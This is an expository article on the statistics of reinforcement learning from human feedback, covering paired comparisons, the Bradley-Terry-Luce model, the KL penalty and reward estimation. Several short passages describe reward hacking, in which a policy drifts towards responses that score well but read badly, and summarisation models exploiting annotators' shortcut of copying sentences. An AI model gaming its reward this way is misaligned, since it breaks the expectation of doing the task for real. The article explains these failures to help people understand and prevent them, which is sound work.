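# The statistics of reinforcement learning from human feedback: preference models, reward estimation and the choice of comparisons

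## How comparisons become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers apply it to models that already write fluently, to make their answers more helpful, accurate or safe. Nobody has a formula for these qualities, so the method fits a score to the judgements and then trains the model to produce answers that score highly. The first step resembles the analysis of paired comparisons, and the second resembles choosing an action based on an uncertain estimate. Statisticians studied both problems long before language models existed.

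A prompt, written x, is the text that a user sends, and a response, y, is the text that comes back. A language model does not hold one fixed answer to each prompt. It defines a probability for every possible response, and each run draws one response from that distribution. Since the model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, the probability of a whole response is a product:

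π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring the actions it tries, such a rule for choosing actions at random is called a policy, hence the letter π. Training changes the model's numerical parameters, which changes these probabilities.

Pretraining on a very large body of text teaches a model one skill, predicting the next token. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, points out that the resulting base model continues a text instead of answering it. Given a question, it may produce more questions. The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to a set of prompts and training raises the probability the model assigns to them.

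### Why people compare answers

Supervised fine-tuning could in principle be enough, but good demonstrations are expensive, and for tone, tact or creativity there is rarely one correct response to write down. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, note that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one. For example, a reader who could never write a good sonnet can still say which of two is better. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that methods which infer a goal from demonstrations struggle to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

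A mark out of ten can carry more information than a choice between two answers, which carries at most one bit, but marks are harder to give consistently. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports in a footnote that people in early experiments had difficulty making fine numerical distinctions reliably, and that comparisons were almost as useful as numbers on synthetic tasks. This evidence is modest, but the reasoning is plausible, since two annotators who use a scale quite differently may still agree on the order.

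### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" and the model offers two answers.

- Answer A: "Staling is mostly starch re-crystallising, and that happens fastest just above freezing."
- Answer B: "The cold air dries it out. Keep it on the counter, or freeze it."

A is right about the cause, while B gets the cause wrong but gives useful advice. The sizes below come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper whose three-step recipe became standard.

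The first step is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a base model on demonstrations. These might include a well-written reply about storing herbs. The result is a policy that answers questions in roughly the right manner. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts for this step. The fine-tuned model later serves as both the starting point for further training and the reference policy, π_ref, from which the final model should not differ too much.

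The next step is to collect comparisons. The fine-tuned model generates two responses to a prompt, A and B, and an annotator reads both and picks A. The resulting comparison consists of the prompt, the two responses and the label "A preferred". Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and gathered such labels on 33,000 prompts. To save time, they showed between four and nine responses at once and asked for a ranking, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Pairs from one ranking are strongly correlated, and when the researchers shuffled all pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. Keeping each prompt's pairs together in training prevented this. The labels are also noisy. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, so another annotator could easily have picked B.

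These comparisons are then used to fit a reward model, a function r(x, y) that assigns a number to any prompt and response. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Say it scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, the subject of the next section, converts the difference of 0.8 into a predicted probability of 69 per cent that an annotator prefers A. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the annotator's choice, which is 0.37 for A and 1.17 for B. Fitting adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all comparisons.

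Policy optimisation uses the reward model, the reference policy and a fresh set of unlabelled prompts (31,000 in this case). For each prompt, the current policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts probability towards responses that scored better than expected. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. The result is the final policy, which gives answers like A more often. No annotator takes part in this step. The practical reason for fitting a reward model is that reinforcement learning needs far more scored responses than people could read.

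Developers can repeat the process by drawing new responses from the improved policy and asking people to compare them. In the 2022 work, though, most comparisons came from the supervised models and only some from later policies.

### The objective and its penalty

Policy optimisation looks for the policy that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

E over x ∼ ρ of { E over y ∼ π(·|x) of [ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) }

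Here ρ is the distribution of prompts, and E stands for an average. The first term inside the braces is the expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second subtracts β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. One computes it by averaging log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over responses drawn from the policy. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference policy would seldom give. A response that is ten times as likely under the new policy as under the reference policy incurs a penalty of log 10 ≈ 2.3 times β. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that implementations usually spread this penalty over the tokens and add the reward model's score at the end of the response.

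The constant β sets how heavily distance from the reference policy counts against reward. If the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses, the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales so that the total is one. For the bread prompt, suppose A and B are the only possible answers and are equally likely under the reference policy. With β = 5, the optimal policy gives A 54 per cent of the time, so the rewards barely move it from the reference policy's 50 per cent. With β = 1 it gives A 69 per cent of the time, and with β = 0.2, 98 per cent. As β goes to zero, so does the probability of B, however small the difference in reward and however uncertain the reward estimates.

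The penalty keeps the policy close to its starting model because the reward model was trained only on comparisons between certain kinds of responses, and its scores for other kinds are unreliable. Ziegler and colleagues give this as one reason for the penalty, along with keeping the responses varied and, in their experiments on style, keeping the text coherent and on topic. Without a penalty, the policy can drift towards responses that score well but read badly, a failure known as reward hacking.

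In practice, Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen distance. Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the formula that rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text, because RLHF alone had lowered its results on several public language benchmarks.

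### The same procedure in statistical terms

Liu and colleagues offer a small dictionary between the two vocabularies. Applied to the bread example, it comes out roughly like this:

| In RLHF | In statistics | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt x | Covariate | The question about the fridge |
| Response y | A draw from a conditional distribution | Answer A or answer B |
| Label | Outcome of a paired comparison | "A preferred" |
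| Latent reward r(x, y) | Latent variable (economists' utility) | The unseen worth of each answer |
| Reward model | Estimator of the latent reward | The scores 1.2 and 0.4 |
| Policy optimisation | Regularised decision | Giving A more often, within limits |

The likelihood of a candidate reward function is the probability it assigns to the labels the annotators gave. The maximum likelihood estimate is the candidate with the highest likelihood. Taking logarithms turns the product over comparisons into a sum, so maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising the average loss from the reward-model step.

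Supervised fine-tuning is also maximum likelihood estimation, with demonstrations as the data. Policy optimisation takes the fitted scores as given and uses them to change the policy, without estimating anything or collecting new evidence about what people prefer. An error that would be harmless in a description of the annotators' preferences can do damage here, because the policy moves towards whatever the scores overrate. Most of the statistical difficulty in RLHF comes from using estimated scores to choose a policy.

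RLHF with a separate reward model is called two-stage RLHF. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the main one-stage alternative, fits the policy directly to the comparisons.

### From game clips to chat assistants

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the modern method to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. The name RLHF appeared about a decade later. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the idea could work with deep neural networks, in Atari games and simulated robotics. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and said which they preferred, typically within three to five seconds. The researchers treated the reward as a latent factor behind these choices, fitted it with the Bradley-Terry model, and trained the agent on the fitted reward. About an hour of this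 feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text using GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and added the KL penalty. With 5,000 comparisons, in each of which a person picked the best of four continuations, they produced a model whose style annotators preferred to the original's 86 per cent of the time. For summarisation they used 60,000 comparisons, and the resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. Annotators preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the first three sentences of the source. The researchers suspected that some annotators had treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy, in which case the models had learned the annotators' shortcut.

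Ouyang and colleagues then applied the full pipeline to GPT-3 and to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers were sending. Annotators preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3 in about 85 per cent of comparisons when the models were the same size. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues describe the model as following the stated preferences of a particular group, mainly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them, and do not claim to have captured human values more broadly.

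### Where learned preference rewards remain in use

For mathematics and programming, a widely used alternative is now reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks whether the final answer matches or whether the code passes its tests, and the result is the reward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the same RLHF objective with a check that replaces the reward model. There is then no latent reward to estimate from noisy labels, and the main statistical difficulty, according to Liu and colleagues, is finding any correct responses when they are rare. A program can test for the wrong thing, but its checks don't involve annotator disagreement.

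Some developers now need no preference reward in their reinforcement learning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains leaving it out on the grounds that a program can check the responses to every prompt in that stage, so a reward model would only add noise.

A verifier cannot check most of what people ask a chat assistant to do. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared verifiers with preference reward models by training models with each on different mixtures of prompts. With a verifier, scores on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, were 29.9 after training on mathematics prompts and 35.1 after training on broader prompts from the web. With the reward model, they were 34.3 after training on mathematics prompts and 61.2 after training on chat prompts. Replacing the verifier with the reward model on mathematics prompts lowered performance much less, preserving most of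 the gain in mathematics and reducing code scores by a few points. A language model judges AlpacaEval 2, so the benchmark measures something close to what a preference reward model is built to predict, but the judge alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Many recipes use both kinds of reward. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025. DeepSeek had trained a related model purely on rule-based rewards, and it tended to mix languages in its answers. For R1, the developers brought in demonstrations and preference data in the final stages. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, also puts its preference stage last, on the grounds that a learned reward is easy to exploit and the model should be trained against it as briefly as possible. The recipe collects no new human labels. An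 existing open reward model supplies all the scores, so any human judgement in this stage comes indirectly, from that model's training data.

Human comparisons are also used to train newer kinds of reward model. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) studies generative reward models, which write out an evaluation before giving a verdict. The researchers train them on four public preference collections, one of which contains labels and written reasons from professional annotators. They first have a large language model evaluate every pair, then discard the pairs where its verdict contradicts the label. This removes some mistakes, but presumably also some real differences of opinion, which a statistician would want to keep.

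The main alternative to comparisons for open-ended tasks is the rubric, a list of explicit criteria that a language model checks one by one. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), rubrics extend structured rewards beyond tasks with a single right answer, but the rewards then depend heavily on whatever does the checking. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses neither human preference labels nor a separately trained reward model, and instead combines rubrics with small programs that test hard constraints. Its reward still includes a separate global score for quality that the listed criteria miss.

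## The Bradley-Terry-Luce model and what it assumes

The 69 per cent in the bread example came from the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, which turns a difference in latent reward into a probability:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

The function σ is the logistic curve. It equals 1/2 when the two rewards are equal and approaches 1, without reaching it, as A's reward increases relative to B's. Equivalently, each response has a positive strength w = exp(r), and A wins with probability w_A / (w_A + w_B). The odds of A over B are w_A / w_B, and the logarithm of the odds is the difference in reward.

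The formula comes from chess, where the German mathematician Zermelo (1929) used it to rate tournament players by maximum likelihood in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, calls the work "far ahead of its time", and statisticians overlooked it until the mid-1960s, according to David and Edwards (2001) in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*. By then Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had independently published the same model, in 1952. They also noticed that the logarithms of the strengths form a linear scale, on which differences are meaningful. Zermelo had missed this, according to *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* (2000). The latent reward in RLHF is the logarithm of the strength.

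Zermelo estimated a separate strength for each player from that player's games. A language model rarely gives the same response twice, so RLHF replaces the list of strengths with a single function of the prompt and response. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a function can also score responses that nobody has compared.

### Three answers, two free numbers

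Suppose the question about bread has a third answer, C, "Fridges are cold, and cold makes things old", and the latent rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0.

| Pair | Difference in reward | Probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.73 | 2.72 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.73 | 2.72 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.88 | 7.39 |

The differences in reward between A and B and between B and C add up to the difference between A and C, so the odds multiply to give 2.72 × 2.72 = 7.39, or a probability of 88 per cent. Any two of the probabilities therefore determine the third. If annotators preferred A to B and B to C 73 per cent of the time, but A to C only 80 per cent of the time, no choice of three rewards would reproduce their behaviour.

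The restriction tightens as responses are added. For n responses, Fang and colleagues count n(n − 1)/2 pair probabilities but only n − 1 free parameters in the model. With ten responses, nine parameters determine all 45 pair probabilities. Having so few parameters lets the model predict comparisons that nobody has made, but those predictions can easily be wrong.

### From Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a condition on how people choose from sets of any size. Let T be the full set of options and S a smaller set that contains option i. His choice axiom requires

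P_S(i) = P_T(i) / Σ P_T(k), with the sum over all k in S

Removing options rescales the probabilities of those that remain without changing their ratios. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) explains Luce's reasoning. People often choose in stages, first narrowing the options and then picking from what is left. For a simple decision, the stages they go through should not affect the final choice, though Luce accepted that they might for a complex one.

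The BTL model follows from the axiom. Let w_i = P_T(i), and assume that every w_i is positive. For the pair S = {A, B}, the axiom gives P(A over B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B). Dividing the numerator and denominator by w_A and writing r_i = log w_i turns this into 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), which is σ(r_A − r_B).

If answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, annotators who see all three pick A as their favourite 66.5 per cent of the time, B 24.5 per cent and C 9.0 per cent. Without C, A's share becomes 66.5/91.0, or 73 per cent, as in the table.

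Choices between pairs alone cannot reveal whether the axiom holds for larger sets. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, note that for binary choice the condition that characterises the model is Luce's product rule:

P(A over B) · P(B over C) · P(C over A) = P(A over C) · P(C over B) · P(B over A)

Each side of the equation describes three labels that form a cycle, and the two cycles run in opposite directions. In the example, both sides equal 0.064. The rule is equivalent to the multiplication of odds.

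### From noisy impressions

Economists usually derive the model from random utility. They assume that an annotator's impression of each response equals its latent reward plus a random error, ε, and that the annotator prefers the response with the higher total. The BTL model results if the errors are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−exp(−t)).

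Write d for r_A − r_B. The annotator prefers A when ε_B < ε_A + d. If ε_A happens to equal t, this has probability exp(−exp(−(t + d))). Averaging over t, with the Gumbel density exp(−t) · exp(−exp(−t)), gives

P(A preferred) = ∫ exp(−t) · exp( −exp(−t) · (1 + exp(−d)) ) dt

The substitution u = exp(−t) reduces this to the integral of exp(−u(1 + exp(−d))) over u from zero to infinity, which is 1/(1 + exp(−d)) = σ(d). A wins exactly when ε_B − ε_A < d, so the difference of two independent standard Gumbel errors has a logistic distribution.

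The idea of noisy impressions is older than Luce's axiom. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that one person judging the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions does not always give the same verdict. He spaced his psychological scale so that the impressions of each specimen followed a normal distribution. In modern notation, with v for the variance of an impression, c for the covariance of the two errors and Φ for the cumulative normal curve, his law becomes

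P(A preferred) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(v_A + v_B − 2c) )

Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, assumes that all the variances are equal and the errors are independent. The BTL model is its logistic counterpart and makes the same simplification, so it has no parameter for the variance of an individual response. In Thurstone's general law, a response that strikes readers very differently on different occasions has a large variance, which makes every comparison involving it noisier.

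Hamilton and colleagues report a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh about when to prefer Gumbel noise to normal noise. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, it will be roughly normal, but if it is the strongest of them, it will typically be close to Gumbel. Nobody knows which better describes a person reading two chatbot answers, and in most cases it hardly matters. Once the normal curve is stretched by a factor of about 1.7, it never differs from the logistic curve by more than one percentage point. In the example, a normal model that matches the two probabilities of 0.73 predicts 0.89 for A over C, where the logistic model predicts 0.88. That gap would reach two standard errors only with about 4,000 labels on that one pair.

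The curves do differ in the tails. At a reward difference of 6, the weaker response has a one in 400 chance of being preferred under the logistic model and about a one in 4,700 chance under the rescaled normal model. Mistakenly labeling the weaker response as preferred therefore adds a loss of 6.0 under the logistic model and about 8.5 under the normal one, so a few such mistakes can affect a normal fit more.

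Hamilton and colleagues collect about two dozen derivations of the BTL model. One maximizes the entropy, or uncertainty, of the pair probabilities while requiring each player's expected number of wins to equal the observed number. The solution is the BTL model. Such derivations make the model a reasonable default, but they are not evidence that annotators choose according to it.

### What the labels leave undetermined

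Comparisons depend on rewards only through differences between responses to the same prompt. Take any function c(x) of the prompt and replace r(x, y) with r(x, y) + c(x). The added term cancels:

(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Adding a constant c(x) to the reward of every answer to prompt x leaves all the probabilities the same, so no number of comparisons can determine c(x). The reward is therefore identifiable only up to a separate shift for each prompt. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 for the bread answers fit the labels exactly as well as 101.2 and 100.4. In a linear reward model η·φ(x, y), the coefficient of a feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its length, drops out of the likelihood.

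Rewards for different prompts are therefore not comparable. If a reward model gives 3 to a poem and 1 to an answer about bread, the labels are not evidence that the poem is better. The preference data do not determine the overall level of the rewards for each prompt, so in a neural reward model that level comes from the architecture and training. A developer who keeps only the responses that score above 2 may be choosing them partly by their prompt.

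The shift does not change the optimal policy under the KL penalty, because it multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, exp(c(x)/β), which cancels when the weights are normalised to sum to one. To report a single set of rewards, statisticians fix the shift by convention. Fang and colleagues mention two common conventions, making the rewards sum to zero and setting one item's reward to zero.

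The unit of reward is also a convention, since doubling every reward and every error leaves each choice unchanged. Koyejo's lecture slides, *Human Preference Models*, describe the usual remedy, which is to fix the variance of the noise. The standard Gumbel distribution does this implicitly. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of about 1.81, and raising a response's reward by one unit multiplies its odds of being preferred by 2.72. If annotators judged more carefully, the fitted rewards would spread out even though the responses were the same. Because β is measured in units of reward, a value that suited the old labels might then let the policy move further from the reference policy.

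### Four assumptions in one formula

The BTL model combines several assumptions that can fail separately. One is that a single score underlies all the comparisons. Suppose an increasing curve, logistic or not, converts score differences into probabilities. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C with at least the larger of those two probabilities. Fang and colleagues call this strong stochastic transitivity. In the example, a probability of 0.60 for A over C would violate it, and no increasing curve could produce that result. Circular preferences violate it more severely.

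The logistic link is a narrower assumption. A probability of 0.80 for A over C contradicts the BTL model but is consistent with a single score and a flatter curve. Random clicks by annotators could produce such a curve because they pull every probability towards one half.

The likelihood also treats the labels as independent once the rewards are known. Ouyang and colleagues break this assumption by splitting rankings into pairs. If the three labels in the example were independent, they would form a cycle 13 per cent of the time, but pairs taken from one ranking never do. Fang and colleagues add that standard analyses assume that the choice of which items to compare is unrelated to the items' strengths. A developer who discards pairs that annotators found too close to call breaks this assumption.

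Finally, the model assumes that everybody shares one reward. Thurstone thought it safe to move from one observer to a group only if the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements of a specimen. A probability of 0.73 can mean that each annotator would choose A 73 per cent of the time, or that 73 per cent of annotators firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. These two cases cannot be distinguished when each pair receives only one label from an anonymous pool.

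### The red bus and the blue bus

Luce's axiom implies a property that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing A and B is the same in every set that contains both. In a well-known counterexample, commuters are equally likely to drive or take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. Under IIA, the car and the red bus must remain equally popular, and commuters have no reason to prefer one bus to the other, so each option gets one third. Much more plausibly, half of the commuters still drive and the rest split evenly between the buses, which gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. In terms of random utility, the errors for the two buses are not independent, because somebody who likes the red bus more than usual today also likes the blue one more.

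Paired data barely test IIA, because IIA concerns what happens to the ratio of two choice probabilities when the set of options grows, and in paired data the set always has two members. In the commuter example, the probabilities for car against red bus, car against blue bus and red bus against blue bus are all one half. The BTL model with three equal rewards fits these comparisons perfectly but still gets the three-way choice wrong. Paired data also reveal little about the noise distribution. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that noise other than Gumbel can produce the BTL probabilities for pairs, but that only Gumbel noise produces them for choices among three.

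Pairwise comparisons can reveal the problem when near-duplicates differ slightly in quality. If the blue bus were a little cheaper than the red one, nearly everyone would choose it over the red bus, but each bus would still split the vote with the car about evenly. These choices would break the product rule, though a researcher would need repeated labels on all three pairs to detect it.

The issue matters in practice for text, because almost any answer has many paraphrases. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested the consequences with one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?". They used brief answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions that favoured informative answers 70 per cent of the time and brief ones otherwise. A reward model trained on pairs of answers picked the preferred one in about 70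 per cent of test cases. Another, trained on sets of one brief and three informative answers, did so in less than 50 per cent.

The reversal occurs because the three informative answers split the vote. Together they get 70 per cent of the choices, about 23 per cent each, while the brief answer gets 30 per cent. A model that assumes IIA therefore gives the brief answer a reward about log(30/23.3) = 0.25 higher than each informative answer. An example with one prompt and a simulated annotator is little evidence of how often this happens in practice, but the arithmetic would be the same with people. Xu and colleagues find in their theoretical analysis that two-stage RLHF and DPO fail in this way only when annotators choose among more than two responses.

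### Rankings, ties and presentation order

The standard extension to rankings is the Plackett-Luce model. It builds a ranking from the top, choosing the best response from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. For K responses in the order y₁, y₂, …, y_K, the probability is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ y_K | x) = ∏ₖ₌₁ᴷ⁻¹ exp(r(x, yₖ)) / Σⱼ₌ₖᴷ exp(r(x, yⱼ))

If responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the order A, B, C has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.49, and the reverse order has probability 0.02. When K = 2, the formula is the BTL model. The formula's first factor alone gives the probability that a response is chosen as the best of K. Ziegler and colleagues used this format when they asked people to choose the best of four continuations.

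Every stage of the Plackett-Luce model obeys Luce's axiom, so the model has the same problem with the two buses. Splitting a full ranking into pairs avoids the split vote, since commuters who rank all three options still put the car above the red bus half of the time. However, pairs from the same ranking are correlated.

Annotators sometimes find two responses equally good, and the basic model has no such outcome, as *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) notes. Zermelo counted a draw as half a win for each player. Rao and Kupper, in 1967, introduced a threshold τ ≥ 0 that the difference in impressions must exceed before the annotator declares a preference. With d again for r(x, A) − r(x, B):

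P(A preferred) = σ(d − τ), P(B preferred) = σ(−d − τ), P(tie) = 1 − σ(d − τ) − σ(−d − τ)

Davidson's model of 1970 instead gives the tie a strength of its own, proportional to the geometric mean of the two responses' strengths, with a constant ν ≥ 0:

P(A preferred) = w_A / (w_A + w_B + ν√(w_A w_B)), P(tie) = ν√(w_A w_B) / (w_A + w_B + ν√(w_A w_B))

Both models make ties most likely between responses with equal rewards, and both reduce to BTL when their extra parameter is zero. If a developer discards the ties, the remaining labels follow the BTL model with the original rewards under Davidson's model, but under Rao and Kupper's, a BTL model fitted to those labels overestimates the differences in reward. For example, with d = 1 and τ = 0.5, A wins 62 per cent of comparisons and B wins 18 per cent, so the fitted model would estimate d as 1.23.

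Position can matter as well. An annotator may lean towards whichever response comes first, much as a football team benefits from playing at home. Fang and colleagues describe a version of the model with covariates that includes home advantage as a special case. Applied to comparisons of text, it adds one constant, δ:

P(first response preferred) = σ( r(x, y_first) − r(x, y_second) + δ )

With δ = 0.2, the first of two equally good responses wins 55 per cent of the time. A response that is better by one unit wins 77 per cent of the time when it comes first and 69 per cent when it comes second. If developers randomise the order, the average is 72.9 per cent, very close to the 73.1 per cent predicted without δ, so ignoring an effect of this size does little harm. But if the new model's response always comes first, developers cannot separate δ from a real difference in quality using these data.

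## Estimating the latent reward from comparisons

Under the BTL model, the probability of each label depends on a difference in latent reward, so a statistician can work backwards from the labels to the rewards. For comparison i, let xᵢ be the prompt, wᵢ the preferred response and lᵢ the rejected one. The log-likelihood of a reward function r is

ℓ(r) = Σᵢ log σ( r(xᵢ, wᵢ) − r(xᵢ, lᵢ) )

To see how fitting changes the rewards, take one comparison of A and B. Let z be 1 if the annotator prefers A and 0 otherwise, and let p = σ(r_A − r_B) be the predicted probability of A. The comparison contributes z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p), and its derivatives are

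∂ℓ/∂r_A = z − p and ∂ℓ/∂r_B = p − z

The gradient is the observed preference minus the predicted one. If the current rewards give A a 69 per cent chance of being preferred, a label for A raises A's reward in proportion to 0.31 and lowers B's by the same amount. A label for B does the reverse in proportion to 0.69, a larger change because the model gave that label a lower probability. When A receives 69 labels in 100, these changes cancel out.

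Adding up all the comparisons that involve a response gives the number of times it won minus the number of wins the model predicts. At the maximum, the two numbers are equal for every response.

### A fit by hand

Suppose annotators compare the three answers about bread ten times per pair. A beats B seven times, B beats C seven times and A beats C eight times, so A has 15 wins in total, B has 10 and C has 5. Setting B's reward to zero fixes the arbitrary shift. A is as far above an even record as C is below it, so the rewards must be t, 0 and −t. A's predicted wins must equal 15:

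10σ(t) + 10σ(2t) = 15, or σ(t) + σ(2t) = 1.5

The solution is t ≈ 0.76.

| Pair | Observed wins out of 10 | Predicted wins |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 7 | 6.8 |
| B over C | 7 | 6.8 |
| A over C | 8 | 8.2 |

No three rewards would reproduce the data exactly, because the observed odds of A over B and B over C multiply to 5.4, while the observed odds of A over C are 4. The estimate is therefore a compromise. With ten labels per pair, chance typically moves a count by about 1.5, so a discrepancy of 0.2 in a count is no evidence against the model.

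When the number of comparisons per pair is fixed, the likelihood depends only on each response's total wins, which can hide a bad fit. Suppose A had won all ten comparisons with B, B had won all ten with C, and A and C had each won five against the other. The totals would still be 15, 10 and 5, so the estimated rewards and the value of the likelihood would be the same. The model would still predict that A beats C 82 per cent of the time, although A won only half of those comparisons. A developer would notice this only by checking each pair separately.

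### When a finite estimate exists

The log-likelihood is a concave function of the rewards, so an optimization algorithm cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. However, the function may have no maximum. If A beats B and C every time, raising A's reward always improves the fit, because σ approaches 1 but never reaches it. A's estimated reward therefore goes to infinity. The estimated difference between B and C stays finite, at log(7/3) ≈ 0.85 if B beats C seven times out of ten.

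In 1957 the mathematician L. R. Ford gave the condition for a finite estimate to exist and be unique up to a shift. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) states it in terms of a graph in which each response is a point and an arrow runs from the winner to the loser of each comparison. The condition holds if one can follow the arrows from any response to any other. Equivalently, however one divides the responses into two groups, each group must have won at least once against the other. If no response in one group was compared with any in the other, the data do not determine the gap between the groups. If the groups were compared and one won every time, the estimated gap is infinite.

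Statisticians usually handle unbeaten responses by penalising large rewards or adding a fraction of a win to each side. If A beats B ten times out of ten and each side receives an extra half win, the estimated difference in reward is log(10.5/0.5) = 3.0. With an extra tenth of a win, it is 4.6. The data show only that the difference is large, so its estimated size depends on the correction.

A classical way to compute the estimate is the minorisation-maximisation algorithm, a version of which Zermelo used for his chess ratings. Write Wᵢ for the total wins of response i, Nᵢⱼ for the number of times it met response j, and wᵢ for its strength, exp(rᵢ). The log-likelihood is then

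Σᵢ Wᵢ log wᵢ − Σᵢ<ⱼ Nᵢⱼ log(wᵢ + wⱼ)

The second sum is awkward because it ties the strengths together. The algorithm replaces each term −log(wᵢ + wⱼ) with its tangent at the current strengths. This gives a simpler function that touches the likelihood at the current point and lies below it everywhere else, so maximising the simpler function can never lower the likelihood. Each strength then has its own update:

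new wᵢ = Wᵢ / Σⱼ [ Nᵢⱼ / (wᵢ + wⱼ) ]

In the example, the strengths all start at 1, and the first update changes them to 1.5, 1 and 0.5. Further updates bring their ratios to 2.13 : 1 : 0.47, whose logarithms are 0.76, 0 and −0.76.

### Sharing rewards through features

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts two uses of the Bradley-Terry model. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models, the competitors are the language models. The paper cites data with 1.7 million votes on 130 models, or about 26,000 involving each model. In reward modelling, the competitors are individual responses, and each one typically appears in a single comparison. N responses then yield N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores from randomly chosen pairs takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

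The graph for such data consists of isolated pairs, each with one arrow. Ford's condition fails for every pair, so the best-fitting difference in reward within each pair is infinite. Fang and colleagues note that any overall ranking also requires a connected graph. More labels of the same kind would only add more isolated pairs, so the estimate has to use information from similar responses.

The simplest way is a linear reward model, r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), where φ lists numerical features of the response and η their coefficients. The BTL probability becomes

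P(A preferred to B | x) = σ( η·[φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)] )

This is logistic regression on the difference between the two feature vectors, with no intercept. For example, let the first feature be 1 if an answer explains the cause correctly, and the second be 1 if it gives practical advice. Answer A has features (1, 0) and answer B has (0, 1). With η = (1.2, 0.4), their rewards are 1.2 and 0.4, as in the original example. A label favoring A now moves the coefficients in proportion to 0.31 × (1, −1). This raises the reward of every correct explanation, including explanations about tax returns that nobody has compared.

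As with features of the prompt, the labels cannot determine the coefficient of a feature that both responses always share.

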